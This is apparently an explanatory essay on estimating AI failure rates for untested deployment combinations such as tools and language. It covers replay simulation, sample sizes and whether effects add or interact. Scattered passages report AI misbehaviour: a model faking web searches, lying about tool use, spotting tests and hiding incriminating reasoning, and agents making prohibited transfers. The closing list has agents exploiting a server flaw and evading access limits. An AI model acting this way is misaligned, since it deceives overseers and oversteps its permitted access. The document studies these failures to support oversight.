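The log contains three combinations that differ from the empty one in a single condition. A replay can start from any of them.

| Stored conversations | Failures per 10,000 in the log | What the operator changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumers in Swahili, tools off | 45 | Switches on tools |
| Consumers in English, tools on | 60 | Translates the conversation |
| Businesses in Swahili, tools on | 90 | Applies consumer settings |

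Account settings are the easiest to change. The operator replaces the standing instructions, permissions and content filters of a business account with those of a consumer account. The replay has to include every layer that differs, because a filter outside the model may block a harmful output.

The operator has to translate the whole conversation up to the request, including earlier replies that the model might never have given in Swahili. Machine translation may also remove spelling mistakes, slang and switches between Swahili and English. The operator can check the translation by having native speakers rewrite a sample of the requests and seeing whether the failure rate changes.

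Tools are the most difficult, because their results depend on files, websites and other things outside the conversation. Letting an untested system act on live services could cause the harm that the operator wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to simulate the response to each tool call, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. They then used another model to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It picked the simulated session as the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where guessing would give 50%. But if a stored conversation ran without tools, it contains no tool calls for the simulator to imitate.

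The first row of the table is the natural starting point for deciding whether to give tools to Swahili-speaking consumers, because it covers the people who would get them. To estimate main effects, the operator would also have to weight the replayed requests so that they resemble the whole log.

The operator can test the replay on a combination that does occur. Replaying Swahili business conversations that ran without tools, but with tools switched on, should give about 90 failures per 10,000 after weighting. If it gives 150, the simulated tools are probably faulty, and the estimate for consumers would be suspect too.

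### How many replays it takes

Suppose two assumptions predict different failure rates for an empty combination, 60 per 10,000 if the effects of tools and language add up and 120 if they multiply. If both assumptions fit the other combinations perfectly, no quantity of logs would separate them. The number of replays needed to do so is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.8416\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

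where $p_0=0.006$ and $p_1=0.012$ are the two rates. The constant 1.96 sets the chance of wrongly rejecting the lower rate at 5%, and 0.8416 gives an 80% chance of rejecting it if the higher rate is true. Substituting the rates gives

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.0772+0.8416\times0.1089}{0.006}\right)^2\approx1{,}640.$$

The operator would expect about 10 harmful outputs at the lower rate and 20 at the higher one. With such small counts, the formula slightly overstates the test's power. An exact test would need 17 harmful outputs to reject the lower rate, which reduces the power to about 76%. If the operator instead wants to reject the higher rate when the lower one is true, the test takes about 2,150 replays.

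Measuring the rate precisely takes more replays than choosing between two predictions. If 20 of the 1,640 replays were harmful, the estimate would be 122 per 10,000, with a 95% interval of about 75 to 188. Reducing the margin of error to 20 per 10,000 would take about 11,400 replays. In the example with one empty combination, however, the sampling error from 1,640 replays would add a margin of only about 13 per 10,000 to the main effect of tools, a quarter of the margin for the missing rate.

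The calculation assumes 1,640 different requests. Replaying 164 requests ten times each gives less information, because some requests are much more likely to fail than others. If the correlation between runs of the same request were 0.3, the operator would need 3.7 times as many runs ($1+9\times0.3$), or about 6,100.

### An experiment, a simulator and a log

*The Partial Testimony of Logs*, by Jikai Jin and Vasilis Syrgkanis, formally describes how to combine replays and logs. The question is how well each of several language models would do if everyone used it. The causal graph has five variables: the context $X$ (such as the request), the user's hidden state $U$, the chosen model $A$, its output $M$ and a score $Y$ between 0 and 1.

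The hidden state affects both the choice of model and the score. For example, a reader who likes short summaries may choose a model known for them and also rate its summaries highly. The model affects the score only through its output, and the hidden state has no direct effect on the output.

The analyst has three sources of data. The log is large, but users chose the models themselves. A small experiment assigns models at random and records the scores. A simulator reruns any model on stored contexts, but its outputs have no scores.

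Jin and Syrgkanis make five assumptions:

1. The experiment assigns models at random.
2. The simulator produces each output with the same probability as the deployed model would, and produces only outputs that could also occur in the experiment.
3. All the sources measure the same outcome, and the same context, output and user state lead to the same distribution of scores in each.
4. For a given context and model, the output does not depend on the user's hidden state.
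5. The contexts in the experiment come from the population of interest.

Let $r^*(x,m)$ be the average score in the experiment for output $m$ in context $x$. The theorem states that

$$E[Y(a)\mid X=x]=E_{M\sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid x,a)}\left[r^*(x,M)\right]$$

where $Y(a)$ is the score a user would give under model $a$, and $p_{\text{sim}}$ is the distribution of the simulator's outputs. Averaging over contexts gives the value of the model.

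In the proof, random assignment and the fourth assumption make the hidden state independent of both model and output within each context, so $r^*$ doesn't compare different kinds of users. The third assumption means that $r^*$ still applies when everyone uses model $a$. The second supplies the outputs to score, and the fifth ensures that the average is over the right contexts. The proof doesn't use the log, so the log helps only by making the estimate more precise.

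The theorem covers only models that the experiment included. The simulator isn't needed for those models, because the average score under random assignment already gives the answer. It is needed for a model that the experiment left out, which is the equivalent of an empty combination. The same proof works for such a model if each output it could produce could also have come from at least one model in the experiment.

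### What the log adds

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of estimating the scores. They measured regret, the score lost by following a method's recommendations instead of choosing the best model for each context. One test used scores generated from a known rule, in 24 settings that combined six strengths of confounding, logs of 2,000 or 20,000 entries, and experiments with 20 or 100 scores. Another test used real summaries of news articles.

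| Method | How it uses the log | Wins with known scoring rule | Extra regret in summarisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVCI | Pools logged and experimental scores | 12 | 4.8% |
| OBS-Only | Uses logged scores alone | 4 | 7.9% |
| Grounded | Fits logged scores, then corrects them with the experiment | 2 | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | Ignores the log | 5 | 8.8% |
| CVCI-Residual | Fits logged scores, then estimates a correction from both sources | 1 | 24.0% |
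| Representation-EXP | Learns features from the log, then fits experimental scores | 0 | 77.6% |

The last column gives the average increase in regret over the best method in each of 48 settings.

With a known scoring rule, the log helped most when the experiment was small. With 20 experimental scores and 20,000 log entries, CVCI did best at all six strengths of confounding. When the number of experimental scores rose to 100 and the log stayed the same, EXP-Only did best at five of the six.

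A bigger log could also make the log-based methods worse. EXP-Only ignores the log, so its regret was the same for both log sizes. With 100 experimental scores, at each of those five strengths, its regret was higher than that of at least one log-based method when the log had 2,000 entries, but lower than that of every log-based method when the log had 20,000. The methods that had done better than EXP-Only with the smaller log must therefore have got worse as the log grew, although the differences were only a few thousandths of a point.

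The summarisation test used 48 articles and 20 summarising systems, and a language model graded the summaries. The simulated log and experiment drew on the same stored summaries, so neither reflects how real users choose. The results were also noisy. EXP-Only does not use the log, yet with 20 experimental scores its average regret was 0.0170 in the runs with the smaller log and 0.0140 in those with the larger one. That difference is larger than CVCI's lead over OBS-Only.

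Regret may be the wrong measure for an operator who wants to know a failure rate. Jin and Syrgkanis also checked how accurately four of the methods estimated each model's average score. Representation-EXP, which gave the worst recommendations, had the smallest error, at 0.020 compared with 0.048 for CVCI. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.020 equals 200 per 10,000, more than any rate in the invented log.

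The coding test used stored patches for real software bugs. Representation-EXP did best when the score depended mainly on how small and focused a patch was, while OBS-Only and CVCI did better when fixing the bug mattered more. In 20 of the 25 settings, the two best methods differed by less than 0.0015. Jin and Syrgkanis conclude that no method is best everywhere and that operators should still confirm deployment decisions with a live randomised test.

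### From a choice of model to a set of conditions

The treatment in this theory is the choice of model. Using a harm label instead of a user's rating simplifies the problem. If graders can judge harm from the request and the output alone, the user's hidden state doesn't affect the score, so the operator can grade replayed outputs without an experiment on users. This is why the sample-size calculation needed only replays. Grading this way doesn't work when the harm depends on who is asking, as when a chemistry teacher and someone planning an attack receive the same answer.

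Replacing the choice of model with a combination of conditions also creates problems. Unlike choosing a model, changing the language changes the request, so the operator would have to define the context as the meaning of the request and count the translation as part of the treatment.

Account type may affect the label directly. The operator's rules might allow an answer for a security company but prohibit it for consumers, so the grader needs to know the account type as well as the output.

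When the model has tools, the output is a sequence of calls and results. An experiment without tools produces no such sequences to score. An experiment with tools in English could provide scores for them, if graders judge the same actions the same way in both languages.

### How well replays have predicted deployment

OpenAI has compared replays with what happened after release. Williams and colleagues took conversations with one model, cut each off after a user's message and had the next model write the reply. They measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and again in real traffic. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the main forecasts before looking at the results.

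Across three releases and 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence of accuracy because the rates ranged from about one to several hundred per 100,000 replies, so a forecast could be wrong by a factor of two without lowering the correlation much. Predicting the direction of change is a harder test. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts.

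However, replay was no more accurate on average than a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. Replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in eight. This result is less discouraging for an empty combination, which has no previous rate to use as a forecast.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where a perfect replay should reproduce the real rates. Most of the largest errors appeared there too, so they came from differences between the replay and the real product. Without those differences,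 the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a better result for the same check on GPT-5.5, with a median error of a factor of 1.2. But OpenAI had changed its replay software too much to fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5. To predict the effect of moving to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared replays of the two models, so that errors common to both would cancel.

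An operator could do the same by replaying Swahili consumer conversations with tools off and on. If the replays with tools off gave 54 failures per 10,000 instead of the 45 in the log, the operator might divide both results by 1.2. This assumes that replaying inflates the failure rate by the same factor with tools on, which is doubtful because simulated tools can only cause errors when the model uses them.

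Such errors make it harder to tell a true rate of 60 from one of 120. If the replay could be wrong by a factor of 1.2 in either direction, a rate of 60 might appear as high as 72 and a rate of 120 as low as 100. Telling them apart would then take about 7,900 replays instead of 1,640. If the replay could be wrong by a factor of more than 1.41, the two ranges would overlap and no number of replays would be enough.

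Replay also works less well when the stored conversations come from a different kind of use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 with five newer OpenAI models. The forecasts were off by a factor of roughly three on average. For the six categories most closely connected to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. The public conversations were mostly short chats and contained few of the situations in which agents go wrong. Conversations that ran without tools may be a poor starting point for the same reason.

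All of these studies changed the model, not the language or account type. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do, and giving tools to users who have never had them is such a change.

### Later turns, tests and new users

A replay of one reply doesn't reproduce what the user would have written next. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were replacing one chat model with another. Tools could change the conversation much more, since a user who sees search results may ask for something different.

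The rate per conversation can also differ from the rate per reply, depending on how the failures cluster. If 30 in 10,000 replies are harmful and each conversation has four replies, then between 30 and 120 in 10,000 conversations contain a harmful reply. The rate is 30 if all four replies are harmful in each affected conversation, and 120 if only one is.

Multi-turn conversations also violate the fourth assumption in Jin and Syrgkanis's theorem, because the user's hidden aims shape later messages and therefore later outputs. An operator can avoid this by replaying one reply at a time and treating the whole conversation so far as the context. But that conversation took place without tools, so the result may not apply to the conversations people would have if tools were available.

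Simulated tools have no real consequences, since no money moves and nobody receives an email. The grader can often count the attempt itself as a failure, as with an unauthorised transfer. Grading is harder when the damage depends on what happens afterwards, such as whether a deleted file can be restored from a backup.

A model may also behave differently if it detects a test. Replays of real conversations seem to contain few signs of one. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replays and at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests. But those replays had no translated requests, and translation might make a test easier to detect.

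Researchers also look for signs of this awareness in a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning may become less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

Finally, a replay of old requests can mislead because new users may send different ones. In the invented English business data, a tenth of the requests without tools were risky, compared with half of those with tools. Replaying the first group with tools on would give 24 harmful outputs per 10,000 ($0.9\times16+0.1\times96$), but the actual rate with tools was 56. The replay would give the correct rate for the old requests but predict fewer than half of the failures after launch.

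A small randomised launch would include the new requests. The operator could give tools to a random tenth of Swahili-speaking consumers and compare them with the rest. If the failure rate were 120 per 10,000, 1,640 conversations with tools would expose real users to about 20 harmful outputs. The operator could therefore run the replays first and launch only if their failure rate was acceptably low.

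## Whether conditions add up in AI failures

If deployment conditions combined predictably, an operator wouldn't need replays or trial launches. An analyst can test this with experiments that run several conditions together, by hiding one result, predicting it from the others and checking the prediction.

### Adding or multiplying

Suppose nobody has had tools in Swahili, and business failure rates are 10 with neither condition, 40 with tools only and 30 in Swahili only. These rates are compatible with a missing rate of 60 if the effects add (10 + 30 + 20) and 120 if they multiply (10 × 4 × 3).

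Write $p_{00}$ for the rate with neither condition, and $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ for the rates with one of them. The gap between the two predictions is

$$\frac{p_{10}\,p_{01}}{p_{00}}-(p_{10}+p_{01}-p_{00})=\frac{(p_{10}-p_{00})(p_{01}-p_{00})}{p_{00}}$$

which here is 30 × 20 / 10 = 60. The gap is zero only if one of the conditions has no effect. Whenever both matter, "no interaction" in differences means an interaction in ratios, and the reverse.

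The full invented table shows a rate of 90 for businesses with tools in Swahili, which lies between the two predictions. Tools add 60 to the rate in Swahili and 30 in English, so their effect is larger in Swahili when measured as a difference. It is smaller in Swahili when measured as a ratio, because tools triple the rate there and quadruple it in English. An analyst could truthfully report either result, but differences are more useful to an operator who wants to know how many harmful outputs to expect.

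Knowing how failures happen can help in choosing a scale. If tools and Swahili cause failures in separate ways, their effects on the failure rate roughly add as long as failures are rare. If a failure requires two safeguards to break in turn, and each condition weakens a different one, the effects multiply.

The choice between differences and ratios matters less when every pair of conditions occurs together somewhere in the log. With the other seven rates known, and assuming no three-way interaction, the estimated rate for all three conditions together is 115 using differences and about 101 using ratios.

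Some interactions don't depend on the scale. If a condition raises the failure rate in one setting and lowers it in another, taking logarithms or odds can't make the two effects equal.

### Tools and the type of request

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* varied both tools and the type of request. The models worked for a simulated bank that prohibited transfers above $1,000 and the splitting of large transfers into smaller ones. Some requests were baseline requests, and others presented the transfer as an internal adjustment (ambiguous), required arithmetic first (complex), appealed to an administrator's authority, or described an emergency. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B each received 50 requests of each type, once without tools and twice with them, for 1,500 runs in total. The bank blocked prohibited transfers in one tool setting and let them through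 in the other.

A model without tools can't attempt a transfer, so its rate of prohibited transfers is zero for every type of request. If the effects of tools and request type added up, each model with tools would make prohibited transfers as often for every type of request as it did for baseline requests, which was 63% for Llama and 0% for Mistral. The predictions in this table are calculated from the published rates and are not results from the paper.

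| Request, with tools | Llama, predicted | Llama, observed | Mistral, predicted | Mistral, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous | 63% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Complex | 63% | 82% | 0% | 57% |
| Authority | 63% | 44% | 0% | 26% |
| Emergency | 63% | 12% | 0% | 18% |

The worst prediction for Mistral is 76 points too low, and the worst for Llama is 51 points too high. Multiplying the effects instead of adding them doesn't help, because it requires dividing by the rate for baseline requests without tools, which is zero. Compared with baseline requests, an emergency made Llama much less likely to break the rules and Mistral more likely.

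This is a harsh test because the definition of failure partly builds in the interaction. Even without tools, Mistral gave advice that broke the bank's policy for 18% of emergency requests. If bad advice counted as the same kind of failure, adding the effects would predict 18% for emergencies with tools, which is the observed rate of prohibited transfers. But it would still predict 0% for ambiguous requests.

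The results also depend on whether attempts count as failures. For complex requests, Llama attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of runs when the bank blocked such transfers, but completed one in 41% of runs when the bank allowed them.

Both models are old, Mistral 7B is small, and the researchers designed the requests to provoke failures in a single task, so an error of 76 points is a poor guide to the size of interactions in current products. The experiment does show that an operator can't assume these interactions are small.

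### Pressure, language and the system prompt

Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026), in *Lumen-bench*, ran a much larger experiment. They gave 30 models 108 workplace requests that were clearly wrong, such as deleting documents before a court could ask for them. Each request came in five languages and six versions, one without social pressure and five with an added sentence such as a claim that the legal department had approved it. Each run also used one of two system prompts (the operator's standing instructions), an ethical one that told the model to refuse harmful requests or a neutral one that didn't. The models had tools in all 194,400 runs, and another model, o4-mini, judged whether the tool calls carried out the harmful request.

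Harmful actions occurred in 2.76% of runs with the ethical prompt and 13.64% with the neutral one. For requests without pressure, the rates were 2.35% and 12.27%. An analyst can hide the results for pressure with the neutral prompt and predict them from the other rates:

| Type of pressure | Ethical prompt | Neutral prompt, adding | Neutral prompt, multiplying | Neutral prompt, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
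| "Everyone here does it" | 1.7% | 11.7% | 9.1% | 10.7% |
| Urgency | 2.5% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 14.0% |
| Authority | 3.0% | 13.0% | 15.9% | 14.8% |
| Small extension of earlier work | 3.1% | 13.1% | 16.4% | 15.0% |
| Claimed approval | 3.8% | 13.7% | 19.8% | 15.1% |

Adding is off by 1.6 points on average and by less than two points in every row. Multiplying is off by 2.0 points on average and by almost five for claimed approval. In four of the five rows, the observed rate lies between the two predictions, as it does in the invented log.

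Adding the effects looks more accurate here than it is, because most of each prediction comes from the effect of the system prompt, which the analyst already knows from the requests without pressure. Ignoring pressure and predicting 12.27% every time would give an average error of 2.3 points. The effect of pressure also changed a lot between system prompts. An appeal to authority added 0.7 points with the ethical prompt and 2.5 with the neutral one, so an operator who used the first figure for the neutral prompt would underestimate the effect by a factor of more than three.

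For language, the calculation is rougher because Bonás and colleagues report the neutral-prompt results only as differences from English. With the ethical prompt, the average rate was about 1.4% in English and 5.4% in Hindi. Working back from the overall rate and the differences in tool use between languages gives neutral-prompt rates of roughly 11% in English and 17% in Hindi. Adding the effects of language and prompt predicts about 15% for Hindi with the neutral prompt, which is much closer to the 17% estimate than the 42% predicted by multiplying them.

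Models vary widely around that average. With the ethical prompt, Llama-3.1-8B carried out 1.23% of the harmful requests in English and 40.22% in Hindi. That difference accounts for about a third of the average gap between the two languages. Among the 28 models with complete data, which don't include Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 2.0 points with the ethical prompt and 4.0 with the neutral one.

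The choice of model is a deployment condition for an operator who sends some conversations to a cheaper model. With the ethical prompt, requests in Mandarin had a higher rate than requests in English in the cheapest group of models (7.41% against 0.81%), mostly because of two Llama models. In a mid-priced group, requests in Mandarin had the lower rate (0.98% against 2.14%), a reversal that would remain on any choice of scale.

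Bonás and colleagues also used a third scale, the odds of a harmful action, in a regression with main effects only. They estimated that the neutral prompt multiplied the odds by 11.5, but the overall rates of 2.76% and 13.64% give an odds ratio of only 5.6. Every model received the same requests with both prompts, so confounding can't explain the difference. It arises because the odds ratio for several groups together need not equal an average of their separate odds ratios when their failure rates are very different. For the same reason, two conditions can appear to interact in the odds for all models together even if they don't interact in the odds for any single model.

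The result that most favors adding the effects is that none of 40 tests, 20 for each system prompt, found a statistically significant interaction between language and pressure after correction for the number of tests. But with the neutral prompt, the estimated interactions were as large as 1.8 points, while pressure itself changed the overall rate by between 1.6 and 2.8 points. The tests could therefore have missed an interaction as large as the effect it modifies. With that prompt, 18 of the 20 estimates were positive, which means that pressure tended to raise the rate more in other languages than in English. This is weaker evidence than 18 independent estimates would be, because all 20 comparisons use the same English results, and an unusually small effect of pressure in English would raise every estimate.

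Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the requests from Portuguese, and no bilingual reviewers checked them systematically, so some differences between languages may come from the translations or from errors in the judge's labels.

The strongest models failed too rarely to test whether conditions add up. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 took no harmful actions in 6,480 runs each. If the runs were independent, each model's true rate could still be as high as about 5 per 10,000. These results also don't carry over to other tasks, since Claude Haiku 4.5 often gave harmful answers after fetching a web page in the experiment by Nawal and colleagues.

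### Language and the two steps to a harmful answer

In that experiment, language affected the decision to fetch a page differently from the answer that followed, and the pattern depended on the model. The table gives averages for three groups of models. The last language group contains Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, which have much less text on the web.

| Models | Step | English | Chinese and Hindi | Four languages with less web text |
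| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small open-weight | Fetched the page | 61.7% | 75.6% | 92.1% |
| Small open-weight | Harmful answer after fetching | 64.3% | 58.4% | 52.7% |
| Medium open-weight | Fetched the page | 33.1% | 41.0% | 39.9% |
| Medium open-weight | Harmful answer after fetching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
| Closed-weight | Fetched the page | 39.1% | 43.7% | 70.9% |
| Closed-weight | Harmful answer after fetching | 46.5% | 67.2% | 60.7% |

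Fetching became more common outside English in every group, but harmful answers after fetching became less common in the small models and more common in the others. An analyst who had the small models' results, but only the English results for the closed-weight models, could add the effects of model group and language to predict the missing results. This would give a prediction that 35% of the closed-weight models' answers in the last four languages were harmful, while the observed figure is 61%.

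The small models appeared to improve because they often didn't understand the requests, which made many of their answers harmless. When Nawal and colleagues asked them to summarise the aim of each request, they succeeded for 99.2% of requests in English but 10.0% to 48.4% in the four languages with less web text. Between English and those languages, the estimated share of unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, while refusals stayed near 25%. An operator who switched to a more capable model could lose this accidental protection.

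The closed-weight models fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but for harmful requests the rate rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. An analyst who estimated the effect of language from harmless requests would predict 39% for harmful requests in Igbo, whether they added or multiplied the effects. Most requests in a deployment log are harmless, so language could appear to have little effect on tool use overall even if it had a large effect on harmful requests.

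All of these runs offered the tool, so they don't directly measure the interaction between tools and language, but they make an interaction plausible. In the closed-weight models, 17.7% of harmful requests in English led the model to fetch a page and then give a harmful answer, compared with between 28.2% and 55.3% in the other languages. This sequence can't happen without tools. However, models can also give harmful answers from memory, and fetching might replace some of those answers instead of adding to them. Measuring the interaction would require the total rate of harmful answers with and without tools in each language.

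"Language" can also stand for several conditions at once. When Nawal and colleagues translated only the fetched page, harm did not consistently increase. Requiring the closed-weight models to answer in the page's language raised the share of harmful answers by 12.3 percentage points for Chinese and Hindi but by only 1.4 for Igbo and Swahili. Translating the system prompt and tool descriptions made these models fetch pages for harmful requests more often, by 5.8 to 12.1 points. The researchers changed these components one at a time, so their results don't show whether the effects add up. A product with Swahili menus and instructions may fail at a different rate from an English product that receives a message in Swahili.

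### Tests of chatbots and tests of agents

Government safety institutes have tested chatbots in one exercise and agents in another, but subtracting one set of results from the other could mislead. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 as chatbots in ten languages. Human annotators judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test of two models as agents with simulated tools in nine languages. The models passed about 46% and 23% of the tests on average.

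The drop can't be attributed to tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the agent tests, acknowledges that the models, amount of data and topics differed between the exercises. The scoring also differed. An agent could fail because it refused a harmless task or, in some tests, because it couldn't use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

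Comparisons within each exercise are more useful, because both models faced the same tasks in the same languages. In the agent tests, the larger model did better in English than in other languages, but the smaller one didn't. This could be an interaction between model and language, but each model attempted only 156 tasks in each language, once each. If the results are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference between the two models' language gaps is about 15 points, so the tests could detect only a very large interaction.

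In the chatbot tests, the effect of language depended on the type of harm. Protection against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules, was weaker outside English. For privacy, English did worse than other languages. Its acceptability was about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other. These gaps are probably overstated, because the best of several languages scores high partly by chance.

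### Experiments that found no interaction

Some factorial experiments on AI find that conditions add up. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) tested groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents in a coercive scenario. Each group had a visible leader, a hidden coordinator or no leader, and its agents received either minimal instructions or long ethical ones. The outcome was an index based on how much the agents wrote in private and how often certain words appeared. The type of leadership had a clear effect on the index, but its interaction with the instructions was not significant (F = 0.578, p = 0.56).

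The experiment had 25 runs in each combination. If the index varies by about one unit between runs, the margin of error on an interaction between the instructions and hiding the leader is about 0.8 units. With the long ethical instructions, the index differed by about 1.0 between groups with a hidden coordinator and groups with a visible leader, so the experiment could have missed an interaction almost as large as that difference. The index also doesn't measure harm. In a second task, the groups reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. Every group found at least one, so the result was 100% in every combination and couldn't show an interaction.

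Evidence that deployment conditions have a large effect on AI failures doesn't show whether their effects add up. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 models on radiology questions under six conditions, such as no reference material, notes by a clinician or automatic retrieval. The condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, compared with 8% for the model family. But they tested each condition separately, so the results can't show how the conditions combine.

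Ordinary software provides better evidence that high-order interactions are rare. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined failure reports for products including medical devices, a web browser and a web server. Most failures required only one or two conditions, and none required more than six. Testers use this finding to choose a small set of runs that together contain every pair or triple of settings.

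In the invented log, every pair of settings occurs somewhere. Businesses have used tools in Swahili, and consumers have used tools in English and have used the product in Swahili without tools. If every fault needed at most two conditions, each fault would have had some chance to appear. That is reassuring about unknown kinds of failure, but it doesn't give the failure rate for consumers who use tools in Swahili. If nobody had ever used tools in Swahili, the log would be missing that pair, and testers would run it instead of predicting its result.

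Adding the effects of conditions also fails when a fault needs only two of them. If a program crashes only when both are present, its failure rate is 0% with neither condition, 0% with either one alone, and 100% with both, but adding predicts 0% with both.

### Interactions among three conditions

An operator with no data on tools in Swahili has little reason to assume that the pairwise interaction is zero. Adding the separate effects was accurate to within two points for pressure and the system prompt, but it was wrong by tens of points for tools and request type, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Estimating the missing rate from the seven-rate log requires only the weaker assumption that the three-way interaction is zero, but few AI experiments have tested it.

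The results from Bonás and colleagues weakly suggest a three-way interaction between language, pressure and system prompt. The estimated interactions between language and pressure average almost exactly zero with the ethical prompt and 0.8 points with the neutral one. The paper doesn't test that difference, and the shared English results make it uncertain. The difference is small compared with the 11-point effect of the system prompt, but it is about half the average effect of pressure with the neutral prompt.

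The simulated bank provides a more direct test if the choice of model counts as a third condition. The result for Llama with tools and ambiguous requests can be treated as missing and estimated from the other results. Ambiguity raised Mistral's rate by 76 points, so if there were no three-way interaction, it would also raise Llama's by 76 points, from 63% to 139%. The observed rate is 85%. The same calculation for Mistral with tools and emergency requests gives −51%, compared with an observed rate of 18%.

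These impossible predictions arise because neither model can make a prohibited transfer without tools, so the two can differ in their response to a request only when they have tools. More generally, if a failure can't happen without tools, the main effect of any other condition is exactly as large as its interaction with tools, and the interaction between any two other conditions is exactly as large as their three-way interaction with tools. The expectation that effects shrink as their order rises therefore fails.

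Additivity fails in another way if a safeguard breaks only for consumers who use tools in Swahili. If the failure occurs at a rate $r$ in that combination and never in the other seven, then the three main effects, the three pairwise interactions and the three-way interaction each equal $r/4$.

The invented log isn't so extreme, because its users also meet harmful outputs without tools. But real agents can delete files, send emails and move money, and failures in those actions require tools. For these failures, an operator already knows that the four rates without tools are zero, so only the other three combinations with tools can help estimate the rate for Swahili-speaking consumers with tools. Assuming no three-way interaction then means assuming that account type and language don't interact among users with tools, which is a pairwise assumption and much harder to defend.

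## Why combinations are missing and whether the remaining traffic is comparable

The reason a combination is missing also affects how far an operator can trust the assumption of no three-way interaction. If Swahili-speaking consumers never had tools because nobody had translated the menus, the gap is not evidence about how dangerous the combination would be. But if a safety team withheld the tools after a bad test, the gap is a sign of a high failure rate.

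### Four reasons for an empty combination

Yu and Ding mention combinations that are "missing by chance", and an operator can check that explanation by calculating how many conversations to expect. Suppose a log has a million conversations, of which half come from consumers, 30% have tools and 2% are in Swahili. If these conditions were unrelated, about 3,000 conversations would have all three, so chance couldn't explain a log with none. Chance is more plausible when a log has 1,024 possible combinations, because some may have very few expected conversations. A combination with two expected conversations will be missing about 14% of the time, and a longer log will eventually include it.

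A product rule can also prevent a combination of conditions from occurring, for reasons unrelated to harm, such as cost or licensing. A longer log still won't contain that combination, because the rule applies to every conversation.

Sometimes the operator allows the combination but nobody chooses it. Swahili-speaking consumers might not turn on tools because the switch is labeled in English. Translating the label would bring in new users, who may differ from the people now in the log.

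Finally, the operator may have removed the combination because it seemed dangerous.

Yu and Ding's method can still be used when a rule empties a combination, because it needs positivity and no unmeasured confounding only in the combinations that occur. Keeping tools from every Swahili-speaking consumer violates neither requirement, provided that people don't respond by changing language or account. The method also depends on the analyst setting some interactions to zero, and the reason the combination is missing matters for that assumption.

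### When the operator expected a large interaction

Under the earlier prior for the three-way interaction, which has a standard deviation of 10, the missing rate is centred on 115. Suppose the operator measured this rate accurately in a private test and would have launched the combination only if the rate was 150 or less. An analyst who knows this policy and finds no traffic for the combination should expect a rate of about 172. The expected main effect of tools rises from 50 to 64. A less accurate test would shift these figures less, but in the same direction.

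This kind of removal also makes the known interactions a poor guide to the missing ones. If the operator has removed the combinations with the worst interactions, the remaining combinations will make the system look more predictable than it is.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two deployments of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos has weaker safeguards, and organisations working in those fields can apply for it through verification programmes. If the two conditions are vetting and the strength of the safeguards, the missing combination is an unvetted user with the weaker safeguards.

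The logs lack traffic from unvetted customers with weaker safeguards because of the risk of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, people could misuse the model's abilities for wide-reaching cyberattacks or to build bioweapons. Assuming no interaction would mean that weaker safeguards add as many harmful outputs among vetted security teams as among everyone else, but Anthropic vets customers because it expects them to add fewer among the vetted teams.

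Another gap appeared in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link shorteners to get around limits in a tool for fetching pages

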